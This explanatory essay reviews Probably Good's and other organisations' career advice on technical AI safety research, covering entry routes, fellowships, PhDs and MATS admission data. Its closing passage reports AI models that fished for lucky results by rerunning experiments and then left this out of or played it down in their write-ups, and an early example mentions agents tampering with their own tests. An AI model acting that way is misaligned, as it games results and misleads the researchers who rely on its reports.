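# Probably Good's career profile on technical AI safety research

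## Probably Good and its approach to career advice

Probably Good is a nonprofit that gives free career advice to people who want their work to do good. It publishes a career guide and a series of career profiles, including one on technical AI safety research. Each profile covers a single line of work and describes how much good a person can do in it, what the tasks are, how people get in, and whom it suits. Probably Good writes for a broad readership. When it relaunched its website, Probably Good (2023) invited applications for advice from people who were motivated to do good but had little or no contact with effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for the ways of helping others that do the most good.

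Technical AI safety research is scientific and engineering work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. For example, a researcher might build a monitor to catch a coding agent tampering with its own tests. Drafting a rule that requires such monitors is policy work, which is a separate career. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the aims their designers intend. If the designers want true answers but their training method rewards pleasing ones, the system may learn to flatter users, which is a failure of alignment. The career is broader than alignment, since the monitor would be useful even if nobody ever solved alignment.

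### The gap the founders saw

Brothers Omer and Sella Nevo announced Probably Good on November 6, 2020, according to its entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site. Omer had co-founded and run a start-up, Sella led Google's flood-forecasting work, and both had spent several years giving career advice locally. In the launch announcement, they wrote that they had felt for a while that the movement needed a more generalist careers organisation than 80,000 Hours. Then as now the best-known nonprofit in the field, 80,000 Hours concentrated on a short list of problems it ranked as most pressing. It had published a post on the gaps it saw in careers advice, and the Nevos asked it how a new organisation could fill some of them.

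In Probably Good's founding document on impact, they wrote that people who wanted to work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-run future, were "fairly well served by 80,000 Hours". Animal Advocacy Careers had recently opened for people who wanted to work for animals. They found little guidance on global health and poverty, climate change, mental health or scientific research, and most of it was shallow, because no organisation focused on providing it. They also thought that existing advice suited a narrow set of people, and that much potential impact was being lost among those already partway into another career or unable to enter the paths that advisers usually recommended.

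The same document makes another argument, which is in slight tension with the first. The founders thought some people would eventually fit the top-priority paths but didn't yet, for example because they were attached to climate change as a cause or unwilling to move to another country. An easier first step might lead them to a bigger one. This "foot in the door" reasoning assumes that some paths rank above others, which the founders never denied, though they doubted that one ranking should determine the advice everyone gets.

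For its first year, Probably Good referred most people to 80,000 Hours. When it launched the beta version of its website in October 2021, it told Forum readers that the vast majority of people would still gain more from using 80,000 Hours as their first source of career guidance. The founders made an exception for people with a particular reason to hesitate over 80,000 Hours, such as an aversion to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time.

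### Agnosticism and uncertainty

Probably Good differs most from 80,000 Hours in a principle its founders called agnosticism. People trying to do as much good as they can still disagree about ethics and about what the evidence supports. In Probably Good's announcement, the Nevos promised that when such an unresolved question affects a recommendation, they would point out which assumptions make a path promising and which do not. They would still take a side on matters with well-established empirical evidence or a consensus among the relevant professionals. They also admitted that they had not worked the idea out, and listed how to "define and maintain a consistent agnostic worldview" among their open problems.

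The name reflects the same outlook. Several Forum readers disliked it, and one thought it suggested a lack of ambition. Omer Nevo answered that he worried more about people trusting the advice too much and following it with too little thought. He noted that 80,000 Hours had said clearly and often how uncertain its advice was, but readers still treated it as more certain than the organization claimed. In his own one-to-one sessions, he had found it very hard to correct people's expectations half an hour in, so he wanted the uncertainty to be clear from the start.

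In May 2023, Omer Nevo was asked under the website announcement what set Probably Good apart. He replied that its emphasis among causes was different (for instance, it covered a good deal of global health) and that its audience was wider in worldview, geography and education. He wrote that the most significant difference in approach was that Probably Good was "a lot more uncertain about things", which affected its recommendations and the careers it was open to. He gave no example of a recommendation that this uncertainty had changed. This difference is the hardest of those he listed for an outsider to check, and a reader can only look for it in individual profiles.

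### Fit, counterfactual impact and career capital

Both organisations rely on a few shared concepts. One is personal fit, which is how well a person is likely to do in a line of work compared with others who might do it. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful* describes it as the chance of succeeding in a job compared to average. A programmer who does not mind weeks of failed experiments may be a very good fit for laboratory work on AI models but a poor fit for briefing ministers.

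Counterfactual impact is the difference a person makes compared with what would have happened without them. Probably Good's *Counterfactual Impact* (2023) gives the example of a doctor who saves many lives directly but has a smaller counterfactual impact, because other doctors would have done part of the work. Similarly, a charity that turns down one applicant usually hires the next, and *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that the runner-up would probably have had similar skills and values. If the person hired would achieve ten units of good in the post and the runner-up nine, the hire adds one unit to that post. A full count would also add the good the runner-up does elsewhere and subtract the good the person hired could have done in another job.

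Fit affects counterfactual impact because people who perform well above the usual standard are harder to replace. 80,000 Hours' *Personal fit* therefore argues that a difference in performance can lead to an even larger difference in counterfactual impact. Success also builds career capital, meaning the skills, credentials, contacts and savings that improve a person's later options. For example, two years as an engineer at a machine learning company can leave someone with savings, references and experience running large experiments, all of which would help in a later move into safety research.

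### What Probably Good offers in 2026

Most of Probably Good's growth is recent, and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid for much of it. The funder lists four grants totaling about $3 million: an early one of $300,000, then $455,800 in 2023, $250,000 in May 2024 and another $2 million that year. The Nevos moved to a newly formed board after the $2 million grant, and Itamar Shatz, previously head of growth, became executive director.

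Probably Good publishes written advice at several levels of detail. Its full career guide includes chapters on SELF, a framework for judging the likely impact of a specific role. When Probably Good published these chapters, it acknowledged that they drew on 80,000 Hours' research. For people with less than an hour to spare, it condensed the guide into seven articles of about five minutes each. It also publishes career profiles and overviews of causes, from biosecurity to mental health.

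Probably Good now puts most of its effort with individuals into one-to-one advising. It stopped its first advising programme, restarted almost from scratch in April 2025, hired two advisors, and had held more than 500 calls by May 2026, according to its post *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next 10x* (2026). *EA Career Advising Ecosystem Mapping*, a survey of such services, describes the usual format as a single meeting with follow-ups. Probably Good had also run 18 workshops and helped recruit for 11 posts, but the advisors were doing this on the side, so it paused both activities to concentrate on the calls.

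Probably Good says it helped more than 85 people move into impactful careers over roughly a year and a half, and more than 190 change their career plans. It describes the 85 as 17 times the figure for the previous evaluation period, so the earlier figure was about five. A Forum reader asked how many of these moves would have happened anyway. Probably Good replied that it asks people how likely they were to make the change without its help, reads their notes and checks which services they used. It called the method "very much a work in progress". People are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done, so the 85 is better read as a count of people who made a move after using the services than as a measure of counterfactual impact. Probably Good did not break the number down by cause, so it is unclear how many of the 85 went into AI safety.

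The job board has grown fastest. It carried more than 800 roles in October 2025, and Probably Good (2026) reported more than 1,200 in January and more than 1,600 in May. People click through to its roles over 150,000 times a year. About a fifth of the roles are marked "highlighted", a filter for roles whose impact Probably Good is more confident in. At the board's size in May, that would be over 300 roles.

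Four fifths of the roles on Probably Good's board are not highlighted. In July 2026, an organiser of an effective altruism group in Cambridge asked why anyone would need the board, since most of the highlighted roles also appear on a smaller one run by the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The organiser was responding to CEA's post *The EA Opportunities Board now has full-time roles*. Probably Good answered that plenty of impactful roles fall outside the highlighted group, that plenty of people want them, and that it had designed its board for people considering both kinds. It expected considering both to be the right choice for many people once they took account of fit, counterfactual impact and "absorbency", roughly how many more people a field can take on.

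The argument is good but limited. Being confident that a job matters doesn't mean being confident that a given applicant would add much to it. Someone who would be the fortieth-best candidate for a prestigious research job may do more good as the best candidate for an obscure one. But job seekers have to judge a much longer list with less help from the people who compiled it.

### Why a generalist would cover AI safety

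Probably Good's founders originally planned to concentrate on careers that 80,000 Hours was not prioritising, so a profile of AI safety research would have come late or not at all. Their early short-term plans proposed starting with old profiles that 80,000 Hours had stopped updating, because people kept reading them despite a warning that they were out of date. By contrast, 80,000 Hours maintained its own detailed career review of AI safety, *AI safety technical research*. The profiles and guides that Probably Good announced individually on the Forum mostly follow the original plan. In 2022 they covered medicine as well as monitoring and evaluation, and in 2025 they covered operations and policy.

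Still, a profile on AI safety fit one future the founders had imagined for Probably Good, as a "router" that would help people with a first decision and then pass them on to specialists. A router that didn't cover AI safety would omit one of the main fields to send people to.

80,000 Hours has also changed since 2020. Its job board now leans towards AI safety, whereas CEA recalls that it once covered full-time roles across causes equally. In its *Half-year update* (2026), 80,000 Hours, which by then had 50 staff, announced a new edition of its career guide with a chapter on why AI is "the most pressing issue facing society". People who doubt that ranking, or have not yet thought about it, have reason to want an account of the same career from advisers who do not start from it.

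Despite its agnosticism, Probably Good has taken a view on AI. In May 2026 it published an overview of problems that advanced AI could bring beyond the familiar safety ones, including the entrenchment of power and the possible sentience of AI systems. At the time, it wrote that AI matching or exceeding human intelligence "could very plausibly arrive within the next decade".

Yet Probably Good does not present itself as the specialist in AI safety, and in the July 2026 exchange it suggested sending anyone mainly interested in AI safety and policy to the 80,000 Hours job board. Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours agreed, saying that his board selects roles for people who expect transformative AI in the coming years and that people undecided about that will find more variety elsewhere. The division is less strict for one-to-one advice, and in 2025 Probably Good told people choosing between the two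 services to apply to both.

This suggests that the profile suits people weighing AI safety research against other careers more than people who have already chosen it. The profile can also be judged against the founders' promise to show their assumptions on unresolved questions, such as whether and how soon advanced AI threatens catastrophe. By that standard, it should state what has to be true for the career to be worth choosing: that the danger is real and near enough for someone starting now to affect it, that technical work can reduce it, and that one more researcher would add something the next applicant would not.

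## What the profile says about technical AI safety research

The text of the profile on technical AI safety research was unavailable, so this section draws on Probably Good's other publications and may differ from the profile.

### The usual form of a profile

By the time of the 2021 beta website, Probably Good thought its career profiles were mature enough to help a good number of people, especially newcomers to effective altruism.

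The profiles Probably Good later posted on the EA Forum are short. The Forum's estimated reading time is ten minutes for the one on medicine and eight for the one on monitoring and evaluation (checking whether programmes achieve their goals), so each is roughly 2,000 words. A profile of AI safety research at that length could introduce the career, but it would have little room to compare the field's competing research programmes. Probably Good wrote the medicine profile with High Impact Medicine, a specialist group, so a generalist organisation's profile can still have expert input.

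In its career guide, Probably Good judges jobs by the four factors that give its SELF framework its name: problem significance, method efficacy, role leverage and personal fit. Someone considering a job testing whether AI models deceive their operators would ask how serious the danger from deceptive models is, whether such tests do much to reduce it, how much influence the job would give them, and whether they would be good at the work. If no developer acts on the results, the job has little leverage, however skilled the tester. Two jobs with the same title can therefore differ widely on these factors, so deciding that the career is a good one doesn't settle whether to take a particular job.

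### Its views on advanced AI

Probably Good's 2026 overview of the wider problems of advanced AI draws on work by Forethought, a research organisation. Probably Good explains one of these problems by comparing technological development to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls help humanity, as vaccines did, but a few are very dangerous, and people often can't tell which kind they have until they have drawn it. If AI greatly speeds up science, that would be like tipping the urn over, and society would have little time to assess one technology before the next arrived.

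This argument supports working on AI more clearly than it supports technical safety research. An AI system that did exactly what its designers intended could still speed up the development of an engineered pathogen, or help a small group hold on to power. Some technical work would help, such as safeguards that stop a model from assisting with pathogen design, but someone persuaded mainly by the urn argument might do better in biosecurity or policy. The overview also covers how relying on AI for information affects people's beliefs, and the welfare of AI systems. Probably Good thinks this may be a particularly important time for AI welfare.

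### Getting in without experience

In another 2026 note, on entry-level jobs that ask for experience, Probably Good advises readers not to rule themselves out when they fall a little short, because employers usually treat "essential" criteria as a wish list. It also argues that length of experience is only a rough sign of skill, so applicants who can show the skill directly need less experience.

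It suggests several ways to do so:

- Internships and fellowships are often competitive but usually don't require earlier experience, and they show employers that someone has already vetted the applicant.
- Volunteering usually has a lower bar than paid work.
- Independent projects should produce something an employer can look at and should resemble the real job as closely as possible.
- Courses can fill gaps and show commitment, though Probably Good thinks professional certificates may matter less for jobs connected with effective altruism.

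The profile adds that a personal contact at an organisation can make the employer more willing to overlook a gap in a CV. In AI safety, an independent project might mean repeating a published experiment on a small model and posting the code with an account of what failed.

One reader doubted that requirements are as loose as Probably Good suggests. In the reader's experience, technology employers had become choosier since 2024, when junior engineers had to compete with laid-off senior ones. The reader also pointed to Capital One, which says it does not select candidates who lack the basic qualifications for a role, and asked for data on how often employers hire people who fall short. Probably Good's note includes no such data. The objection matters because AI safety employers recruit from the same pool of engineers. The advice to build evidence of skill is more reliable than the advice about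 wish lists, because evidence of skill would also help with a strict employer, provided the applicant meets any formal minimum.

People moving from senior jobs may instead be rejected as "overqualified", which Probably Good treats as poor fit with the particular role. A hiring manager may wonder whether someone who has managed teams for years can still do the hands-on work, whether they will stay, and whether they will expect more pay or seniority than the organisation can offer. Probably Good advises applicants to address these worries in the application and to lead with their most relevant experience, even if something else on the CV is more impressive. A software manager applying for a junior research post would thus do better to describe recent experiments than the size of a former team.

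### Testing fit

Probably Good's interview with Matthew Coleman, who runs the donation-matching platform Giving Multiplier and has a doctorate in psychology, is the most useful material on personal fit. Coleman warns against choosing a field for its ideas alone, and suggests asking whether you would want to do the tasks on a random Tuesday in February. Someone fascinated by neuroscience may not want to spend much of the week running brain scans. Coleman tested this by managing a large laboratory before starting the doctorate, and saw grant applications and hiring as well as research.

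The same test works for AI safety. A person who enjoys reading about deceptive AI could spend a few weekends on a small experiment, including the debugging, before paying for a degree or leaving a job. This is a better test of whether they like the work than of whether they are good enough to be hired for it. To judge their ability, they would need to know how much programming, mathematics and machine learning employers expect, which Probably Good's general advice does not specify.

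## What 80,000 Hours and other entry guides advise

In its career review, 80,000 Hours describes in detail what AI safety employers expect. It also says that, for a person who suits it, technical AI safety research "may just be the highest-impact thing you can do with your career".

### The case for the career

The argument starts from the prospect that AI systems may become powerful enough to transform society within a few decades. Some might pursue aims nobody intended and carry out plans that take away humanity's influence over its own future. That loss might be permanent, so preventing it would matter more than almost anything else a career could achieve. One promising approach is to find technical methods that stop AI systems from behaving this way, and 80,000 Hours estimated that only about 300 people were working on such methods in 2022. Because the stakes are so high and so few people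 work in the field, the career could be an excellent choice even if progress is slow.

A useful method must keep the AI system competitive with less safe ones and keep working as systems improve. A monitor that made a coding agent ten times slower would fail the first requirement, because companies would switch it off. It would fail the second if it caught only agents less capable than itself. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem is "moderately tractable" but says it is highly uncertain about that.

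It also hedges the rest of the case, describing the review as a medium-depth investigation and referring readers to its list of reasons why it might be wrong about AI risk. The figure of 300 people has a 90% range of 76 to 536 full-time workers. The estimate's age is a bigger problem than its wide range. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (June 2025), a list of 67 resources, describes "a growing ecosystem" of groups in the field. One more researcher usually adds less to a larger field, so the field's small size is probably the premise that has weakened most.

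Benjamin Hilton wrote the review in 2023, and 80,000 Hours' *Author archive* lists its last update as August 2024. Someone has made small edits since then, as the text uses the name "AI Security Institute", which the British institute adopted only in 2025. 80,000 Hours still recommends technical research. Its *How to use your career to reduce AI risk*, modified in September 2026, lists it as one of nine AI-focused paths, along with governance and security.

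The edition before Hilton's asked whether readers had a chance of getting into a top-five graduate school in machine learning, and called a PhD the usual first step. Hilton's version gives more weight to what people can build or prove, and presents a PhD as one of several routes.

### Kinds of work and tests of fit

80,000 Hours distinguishes empirical from theoretical research. Empirical researchers experiment on existing AI models and spend much of their time programming. They might test whether a model deceives its users, then try to train it not to. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that nobody has built yet, often by proving theorems. They might define a property that a safe learning algorithm should have, then look for an algorithm that has it.

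Within either kind, a research lead proposes projects and sets their direction, while a contributor mainly carries them out. Empirical contributors need to be very good programmers. Leads need "research taste", which *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (Charlie Rogers-Smith, 2022) defines as the ability to judge whether a research question is worth pursuing. 80,000 Hours thinks that leads probably have more impact in general, but that personal fit matters more than the choice of role. Theoretical contributors have the fewest openings. Most are PhD students, and the main employer outside universities is the Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit.

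80,000 Hours passes on two employers' tests for empirical contributors. Google DeepMind's safety team said it would probably interview people who shared its interests and could reproduce a typical machine learning paper in a few hundred hours. A hiring manager at Anthropic wanted to interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature for a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one.

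In one passage, 80,000 Hours makes the Anthropic test harder by specifying a "complex" feature or a "very serious" bug. The manager's own words, as Rogers-Smith quotes them, include neither qualification. Rogers-Smith also notes, as 80,000 Hours does not, that the test describes people Anthropic would hire immediately and expect to contribute in their first week. Someone who fails it may still reach that level later. Both tests are at least four years old, and AI coding agents can now do much of this work, so a person who passes with heavy help from an agent learns less about their own ability.

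The test for theorists is whether they could have entered a top-ten PhD programme in mathematics or theoretical computer science if they had aimed for one as undergraduates. For future leads, 80,000 Hours uses the rough standard for entering a top-20 machine learning PhD, which is a first-author paper at a workshop and a third-author paper at a major conference. The ability to get into a selective graduate programme is therefore still a test of fit for leads and theorists, but no longer for engineers.

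### Whether to take a PhD

A PhD is close to the default for people who want to lead research, because it gives them years of practice in choosing and running their own projects. Contributors often don't need one, and some later become leads by taking on more of a project's direction. PhDs take four to six years, often with little supervision, and many students find them isolating. 80,000 Hours suggests that people who are unsure first try a project, an internship or a research assistant job. Anyone choosing a supervisor should ask that person's current and former students frank questions.

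80,000 Hours also argues that the choice should depend little on when transformative AI will arrive. People differ so much in how well they suit particular roles that, in its view, the benefit of choosing the right path outweighs the harm from the delay. Students can do useful safety research during a PhD, and can drop out if AI advances faster than they expected. These are good points. Its argument that uncertainty about the date reduces the expected harm from waiting is weaker, because someone who is unsure of the date must also allow for an early arrival.

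Rogers-Smith gave timing more weight. If human-level AI is five years away, a PhD looks like a poor choice, because the student probably won't do any useful work in time. If it is fifteen years away, the delay matters less. The two positions are closer than they look, because 80,000 Hours based its advice on the view that transformative AI was plausible by the end of the 2030s. Its conclusion may not apply to a reader who expects transformative AI by 2030.

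### Downsides and pay

80,000 Hours considers the risk of doing harm the most important downside. An engineer might spend years learning the trade on projects that make AI more capable without making it safer. Researchers also disagree so strongly about methods that some believe certain safety work increases the danger.

Another, more ordinary drawback is that jobs are hard to get, partly because the field is short of managers. The jobs are concentrated in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, although remote work has become more common. Good technical solutions may also be very hard to find. People who leave research for that reason can often use their experience in AI policy, where few colleagues have a technical background.

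The review's pay figure, $222,000 a year, is the median for all software engineers in the Bay Area in 2020. 80,000 Hours thinks it may be too low for AI jobs, including safety jobs at nonprofits, and guesses that universities pay less than companies and nonprofits do. The figure is almost no help in estimating what a junior researcher in London would earn in 2026.

### What other guides add

80,000 Hours based its review largely on Rogers-Smith's guide and adopted its division into leads and contributors, along with most of its tests. Some of the guide's advice is blunter than the review's. Rogers-Smith begins by warning that technical alignment may be the wrong choice for the reader. In Rogers-Smith's view, great work in policy, security or grant-making is probably better than mediocre alignment research, because a small share of people account for most of the impact.

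The guide therefore tells readers to ask people in the field whether they are on track, and to make it easy to say no, for example by explaining how helpful it would be to hear early that they should switch. Rogers-Smith also worried that people would spend a couple of years building skills at an AI company and never move to more valuable safety work, because it is easy to persuade yourself that your current job is helping.

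Other parts of the guide are now mainly of historical interest. In 2022 Rogers-Smith pointed readers to a coding bootcamp at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and to an early round of MATS, which pairs newcomers with research mentors. Three years later 80,000 Hours listed ten fellowships, which are fixed-term, usually mentored research placements. Its main review covers them only briefly, so someone who reads only that review will miss what has become a common way into the field.

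A researcher at Timaeus, a small AI safety organisation, wrote *So you want to work on technical AI safety*, which was online by May 2025. The author has a PhD in combinatorics and worked as a software engineer at start-ups before joining the field. The main advice is to study less and start sooner. People who can't program should learn, but for most others, three to six months of nothing but study is inefficient. A newcomer who picks a small open problem will soon find out what they need to learn and have something to show an employer.

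From there, each piece of work should help the person get a slightly bigger one. They might reproduce a paper that comes with instructions, then one without. Next, they could spend a weekend on an open problem, publish the code, and apply for fellowships, grants and jobs. The Timaeus researcher suggests choosing a problem that a particular organisation cares about and sending it the results, which already puts someone well above the average applicant. Probably Good similarly advises making independent projects resemble the real job.

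The same author advises applicants to prepare for interviews on LeetCode, a website of programming puzzles, until they can reliably solve a medium-difficulty one in about half an hour. A reader objected that such puzzles cover at most half of programming skill and leave out harder things, such as keeping a large program manageable. The author agreed, but replied that interviews don't usually test those things. Experienced engineers may therefore need to practise puzzles that have little to do with the job.

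BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, wrote its advice for software engineers. It thinks they can contribute without much machine learning, for example by turning an experiment that works on 1,000 examples into one that runs on millions, or by finding out why a batch of tests keeps failing overnight. Engineers can also improve the open-source tools that researchers share, such as Inspect, a framework for testing how models behave. BlueDot's author says they are neither an engineer nor a safety researcher, but they took feedback from seven people. The tasks are also concrete enough for an engineer to judge.

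Newcomers still hear much the same advice. *Notes from seeking advice for entering (technical) AI safety (research)* (Madeleine L, 2026) collects advice mainly from one-to-one meetings at an effective altruism conference in Oxford that September. It came down to "Do things. Ideally with other people." Other people are useful because newcomers need to correct mistaken views quickly, and others can help them do that.

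### A worked example

The table shows what each guide implies for a software engineer who is good at their job and has built payment systems for five years but has never trained an AI model.

| Guide | First step | Time | Reason to stop or change course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | Apply now for empirical contributor roles, and try the basics of machine learning | Sometimes under a year for exceptional people; possibly several years | Another career would be a better fit; no fixed threshold |
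| Rogers-Smith | Apply now for engineering roles that need no machine learning, or retrain | A couple of hundred hours for serious work on reproducing papers; no total | Neither enjoying the work nor doing well "after a while", or an honest verdict from people in the field |
| Timaeus researcher | Reproduce a paper that has a walkthrough, then try a small open problem | A weekend or more for the first problem; no total | Drop a problem after a real attempt; no point for leaving the field |
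| BlueDot Impact | Apply now, and ask organisations where they are short of engineering help | Under a week for a first project; no total | None; engineers who aren't strong in machine learning should use the skills they have |

The guides largely agree that this engineer should apply while still learning, and should not resign to spend a year on courses. They differ more over which job to aim for. BlueDot Impact would be content for the engineer to keep building software, but for safety researchers. The Timaeus researcher has in mind a job that mixes engineering with research, as is usual at small organisations, so the engineer would need to find out early whether they like running experiments.

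No guide names a result that should make the engineer give up, which is a serious gap for someone with a salary to lose. Rejections are weak evidence that someone can't do the work. As the Timaeus researcher points out, employers lose less by turning away a good candidate than by hiring a bad one, so they turn away many capable people. Reproducing a paper is a better test. If it takes 200 hours, the engineer could do it in five weeks full time, or in 20 weeks at ten hours a week without leaving their job.

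It would be sensible for the engineer to decide before starting what would make them give up on research roles. For example, they could stop if they dislike the work after those 200 hours, or if two or three researchers who have read the code advise against continuing. Failing to match the paper's results would be weaker evidence, since 80,000 Hours warns that papers can be quite hard to reproduce. Even if the engineer clearly isn't suited to research, they could still build tools, as BlueDot recommends, because that depends mostly on skills they have already used for five years.

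## Where the guides disagree and what the evidence shows

The guides mostly agree that people should apply early, learn by doing small projects, and choose between roles mainly by personal fit. They are less clear about whether someone who could do research should do it, what a newcomer's chances are, whether long training is still worthwhile, and how much good the work does.

### Is research the best use of a suitable person?

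80,000 Hours thinks technical research may be the highest-impact career for someone who suits it. Its *AI safety fieldbuilding* makes almost the same claim about fieldbuilding. Fieldbuilding means bringing people into AI safety, training them and building the organisations that support them, for example by running a fellowship or managing a group of researchers.

80,000 Hours sees a greater shortage of people in fieldbuilding than in technical research. It says some of the most promising fieldbuilding posts are hard to fill because many qualified people choose research or policy. Its *Top career paths* marks six paths as a "key bottleneck", including fieldbuilding, grantmaking and technical governance, and lists technical research without that mark.

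Some of the evidence is about hiring. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied to help run it. Kairos and Constellation, two fieldbuilding organisations, estimate that fellowships will train about 2,000 research fellows in 2026 and only about 300 other fellows. 80,000 Hours also spoke to leaders across the field, who broadly agreed that many people in direct roles should move to fieldbuilding. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many leaders it asked, and as a fieldbuilding organisation it has an interest in the answer.

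The main argument for fieldbuilding is that one person can bring in many others. BlueDot Impact, which has seven staff, has reached over 7,000 people, and almost 1,000 of them now work full time in AI safety. 80,000 Hours reasons that if BlueDot's courses made each of those 1,000 10% more likely to join the field, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, or about 14 per staff member. The 10% is an assumption, but even 1% would mean about ten additional careers.

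The average is less informative about the next person BlueDot hires, who would not add another 14 careers if the first seven already reach most of the people likely to come. The count also needs care because 80,000 Hours estimates that the whole field had just "over a thousand" full-time workers in 2025. Either BlueDot has taught most of them, the field has grown very fast since, or the two figures define an AI safety job differently.

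Senior researchers may be scarcer than fieldbuilders. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and MATS published the results in *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital*. Many talented juniors were arriving, but each senior researcher could supervise only a few before the quality fell, so organisations hired people who needed little supervision. Recruiting a hundred more beginners adds to the number waiting for supervision, but a fieldbuilder can enable a research team's senior members to supervise more people by taking over the team's management.

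*What I learnt co-leading an AI Safety bootcamp* (Hernandez, 2026) argues that the main bottleneck is now political will and market incentives, rather than a shortage of researchers or their support staff. Hernandez had just helped run a five-day course for 19 senior legal, governance and risk professionals, who can demand stricter contracts from AI suppliers. This is a practitioner's judgement, and Hernandez does not measure what another lawyer would achieve compared with another researcher.

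The evidence favours fieldbuilding for someone who would be an average researcher but an unusually good manager or teacher, but it doesn't show that a strong researcher should switch. 80,000 Hours itself says that the median technical job pays more and that people move more easily from direct work into fieldbuilding than the other way, so starting in research keeps more options open. Employers could settle much of the question by reporting how much better they judged their best candidate to be than their second-best for each kind of post. 80,000 Hours thinks the gap in AI safety is often significant, but gives no figures.

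### How likely is a newcomer to get in?

MATS made offers to about one in 17 applicants for its summer 2026 programme. The figures come from MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, one of a set of unsigned analyses on a site separate from MATS's own. They are consistent with MATS's *Summer 2026* page, which describes its largest programme yet, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The number of acceptances comes from *Stream–applicant matching*, another of these analyses.

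| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Won a place on a mentor's ranked list | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |
| Accepted | 108 | 4.9% |

Language models first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then scored the rest on research, technical and soft skills. The scoring removed 1,187 people before any mentor made selections. Of the applicants for empirical research, 6.4% received offers, compared with 5.2% for theory, though many people applied for both.

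Competition has grown quickly. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 878 completed applications three cohorts earlier, so the pool had grown to two and a half times that size. Applying also takes time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025), one rejected applicant reported spending 22 hours applying to MATS, including 13 on applications to particular mentors and five on tests. Some of that work could be reused, since yeedrag found that other fellowships asked similar questions.

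People who reapply to MATS do better than first-time applicants. About a quarter of the summer applicants had applied before, and MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* shows that mentors ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of newcomers. Part of the gap must come from who reapplies, since people who came close the first time have more reason to return. Among empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the figures were 25.9% and 14.6%. MATS plays down this difference, but the margins of error don't overlap. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely accepts people after many attempts.

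A rejection is weak evidence of how good a researcher someone would be. MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave to fellows. In three cohorts, applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Scores on a timed coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The comparison covers only people who were admitted, which makes any test look less useful than it is. Still, it supports the Timaeus researcher's advice to practise coding puzzles to get hired, though it gives no reason to practise them for the research itself.

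What happens after a fellowship is harder to establish. MATS says 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but doesn't explain how it counted them. When it announced an earlier round, it gave a figure of 80% for those who finished before 2025. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay looked at 647 people from nine fellowships and also found that around 80% were working in AI safety. Clay judged by eye what counted as AI safety, found the fellows through their LinkedIn profiles, and included some who were still on a fellowship. People who leave the field have less reason to list a fellowship on LinkedIn, so the true figure is probably lower.

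"Working in AI safety" also covers more than having a job. MATS followed up fellows from a 2024 cohort who had stayed on for an extension and found that 61% were working full time on AI safety within five months. But a third of all those followed up were doing independent research, only 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* advertises that about 70% of recent fellows went on to funded extensions of up to six months, which give them more time in research but not a permanent post. In Clay's data, 11% of alumni did another fellowship.

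Fellows may find it harder to get jobs. If fellowships train 2,000 research fellows in 2026, that year's fellows will outnumber the entire field in 2025, by 80,000 Hours' rough count. Some will be students, some will be part-time, and others will do two fellowships, but employers short of supervisors are unlikely to hire most of the rest. The 75–80% figures are for people who entered when far fewer were competing for the same jobs.

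Newcomers can at least see what mentors want to work on. *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (Pranjal Garg, December 2026) collects the projects and mentor groups that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp listed publicly, and labels each with its research themes. Garg treats each project as a bet on where the field needs new researchers. The number of projects in each theme can help a newcomer choose a practice project, but it is a poor way to estimate the chance of getting a place or a job, because a theme with many projects may also attract many applicants, and a public list doesn't show which projects lead to jobs.

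MATS could use its own records to learn how much the fellowship itself changes a career. It put 63 people on the summer waiting list, each ranked by a mentor. It could compare their later careers with those of the 126 who received offers, since many people in the two groups must have been close in ability. Clay is looking for collaborators on the same question, and several fellowship leaders have told Clay they want the answer.

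### Is long training still worth it?

80,000 Hours thinks fit should matter more than timing when deciding whether to do a PhD, while Rogers-Smith would advise against one if human-level AI were five years away. Someone who starts a PhD in autumn 2027 and takes four to six years will finish between 2031 and 2033.

The junior jobs may have changed by then. The organisations that MATS interviewed in late 2025 expected demand for junior technical work to fall within two to five years. They still wanted people who could run experiments quickly on an existing research programme, but expected AI to take over more of that work. They also found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools, because juniors often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite.

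These are employers' expectations, and nobody has formally checked how accurate MATS's similar 2024 report proved to be. When a reader asked, MATS replied that its earlier categories of researcher still seemed sound, but that the emphasis was shifting towards people who can set new directions.

Recent tests of AI systems suggest why. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (David Owen and Lynette Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a model. It gave each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch compared the results with a method from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's best method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after allowing for how much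 it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 called this fishing in its private notes but mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its write-up. A researcher who trusted the write-ups would have believed the methods worked. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still did not match it.

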